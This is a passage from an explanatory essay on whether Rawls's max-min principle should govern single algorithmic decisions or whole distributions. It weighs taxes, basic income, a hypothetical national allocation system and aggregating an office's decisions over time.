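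### What Rawls wanted the principle to govern

Franke's conclusion fits Rawls's own view of max-min. Rawls called it a macro principle, not a micro one, and thought it a mistake to demand that every change be just when viewed as a single transaction. He argued that if institutions are just and people follow their rules, the resulting shares are just too, and nobody has to keep track of everyone's changing position. The philosopher Robert Nozick, a critic of Rawls, had a related worry that if a principle required a fixed pattern of holdings, people's free exchanges would keep disturbing the pattern and the state would have to keep interfering to restore it.

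*Transparency as design publicity* applies Rawls's procedural view to algorithms. On that view, institutions are justified by the results they tend to produce, not by each decision made under them. Similarly, people can judge an algorithm by how well its overall performance meets its design goals, and then ask only that it be applied consistently. This is a sensible way to treat the thousands of decisions one algorithm makes, but it doesn't solve the problem that arises when several algorithms affect the same people. Two lenders can each meet a max-min design goal and still leave the same applicants worse off in total than other rules would have.

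Researchers can also avoid Franke's objection by not claiming that just decisions add up to a just society. Hertweck and colleagues describe the difference principle as max-min applied in a particular context under specific conditions, so they use the term "max-min" in other contexts. The local principles in *From fair predictions to just decisions*, such as need and desert, are likewise meant for single allocations. But anyone who uses max-min in a single decision then needs a reason specific to that decision. A shop that gives out discounts probably lacks one, but a hospital that gives a scarce treatment to the sickest patient may have one, since a gain elsewhere in life can hardly make up for an untreated illness.

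### Taxes and rules that cover everyone

*Philosophy & Technology*, which had published Franke's paper, carried a response in December 2024, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness*. The response argues that applying the principle locally is not enough to make society fair, and suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income may do more. It also criticises the limits of Rawls's political philosophy and calls for collective action on broader patterns of distribution.

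Taxes can leave the worst-off with more than equal awards would, even when the same person loses every round. If Dana gets 1 unit in both rounds, the unequal awards total 2 units for Dana and 20 for Eli. Suppose a tax then takes 8 units from Eli, but only half of that reaches Dana. Dana ends up with 6 units and Eli with 12, whereas equal awards would have given Dana only 4. With such redistribution, decision makers can pursue larger totals and leave helping the worst-off to the tax system, which is roughly what Rawls had in mind.

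This works only if the transfer happens and the benefit is something that money can replace. A lender that expects no such transfer has a better case for protecting its worst-off applicants directly. No basic income can give a prisoner back the year lost to a faulty parole score, or the self-respect that Gabriel worried about.

A defender of max-min in software can instead point to a rule that covers everyone. The forum post describes a hypothetical national "Allocation AI" that sets each household's income tax, pays its benefits and adjusts its health insurance premiums, using live data on pay, spending and health. The legislature sets the objective, and citizens can't opt out. Max-min would then govern the whole distribution, so there would seem to be no separate decisions whose effects need adding up.

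Such a system would belong to the basic structure on both rival accounts in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, because it has both legal power to coerce and profound effects. A privately owned credit score that every bank uses has profound effects but no legal power to coerce, so the defence is more contested there.

The post rejects the defence because Rawls's institutions have to be judged together. Recruiting software might cancel the effects of a max-min tax program by turning away the people the program helps. That would be a serious problem if the program fixed everyone's taxes in advance, but the imagined program receives each household's pay data every month. If recruiting software lowers Dana's wages, the program can respond with a larger benefit. A system that acts last and has data on the other systems' results can apply max-min to the totals, at least for income. It still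 can't detect or repair everything that other systems do to people, and the surveillance it would need conflicts with the privacy that Gabriel wants to count among the basic liberties.

A public office can do something similar on a smaller scale by adding up its own decisions. An employment service that awards training places every month could apply max-min to what each client has received over the year rather than to each month's places separately. Siddique and colleagues do this for programs that learn by trial and error, averaging each person's results before applying the welfare function. In the example with totals of 4 and 11, an office that planned both rounds together would choose the unequal awards. The office would first have to decide which benefits can make up for one another. A computer course in March may compensate for a missed language course in January, but not for a missed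 disability assessment.
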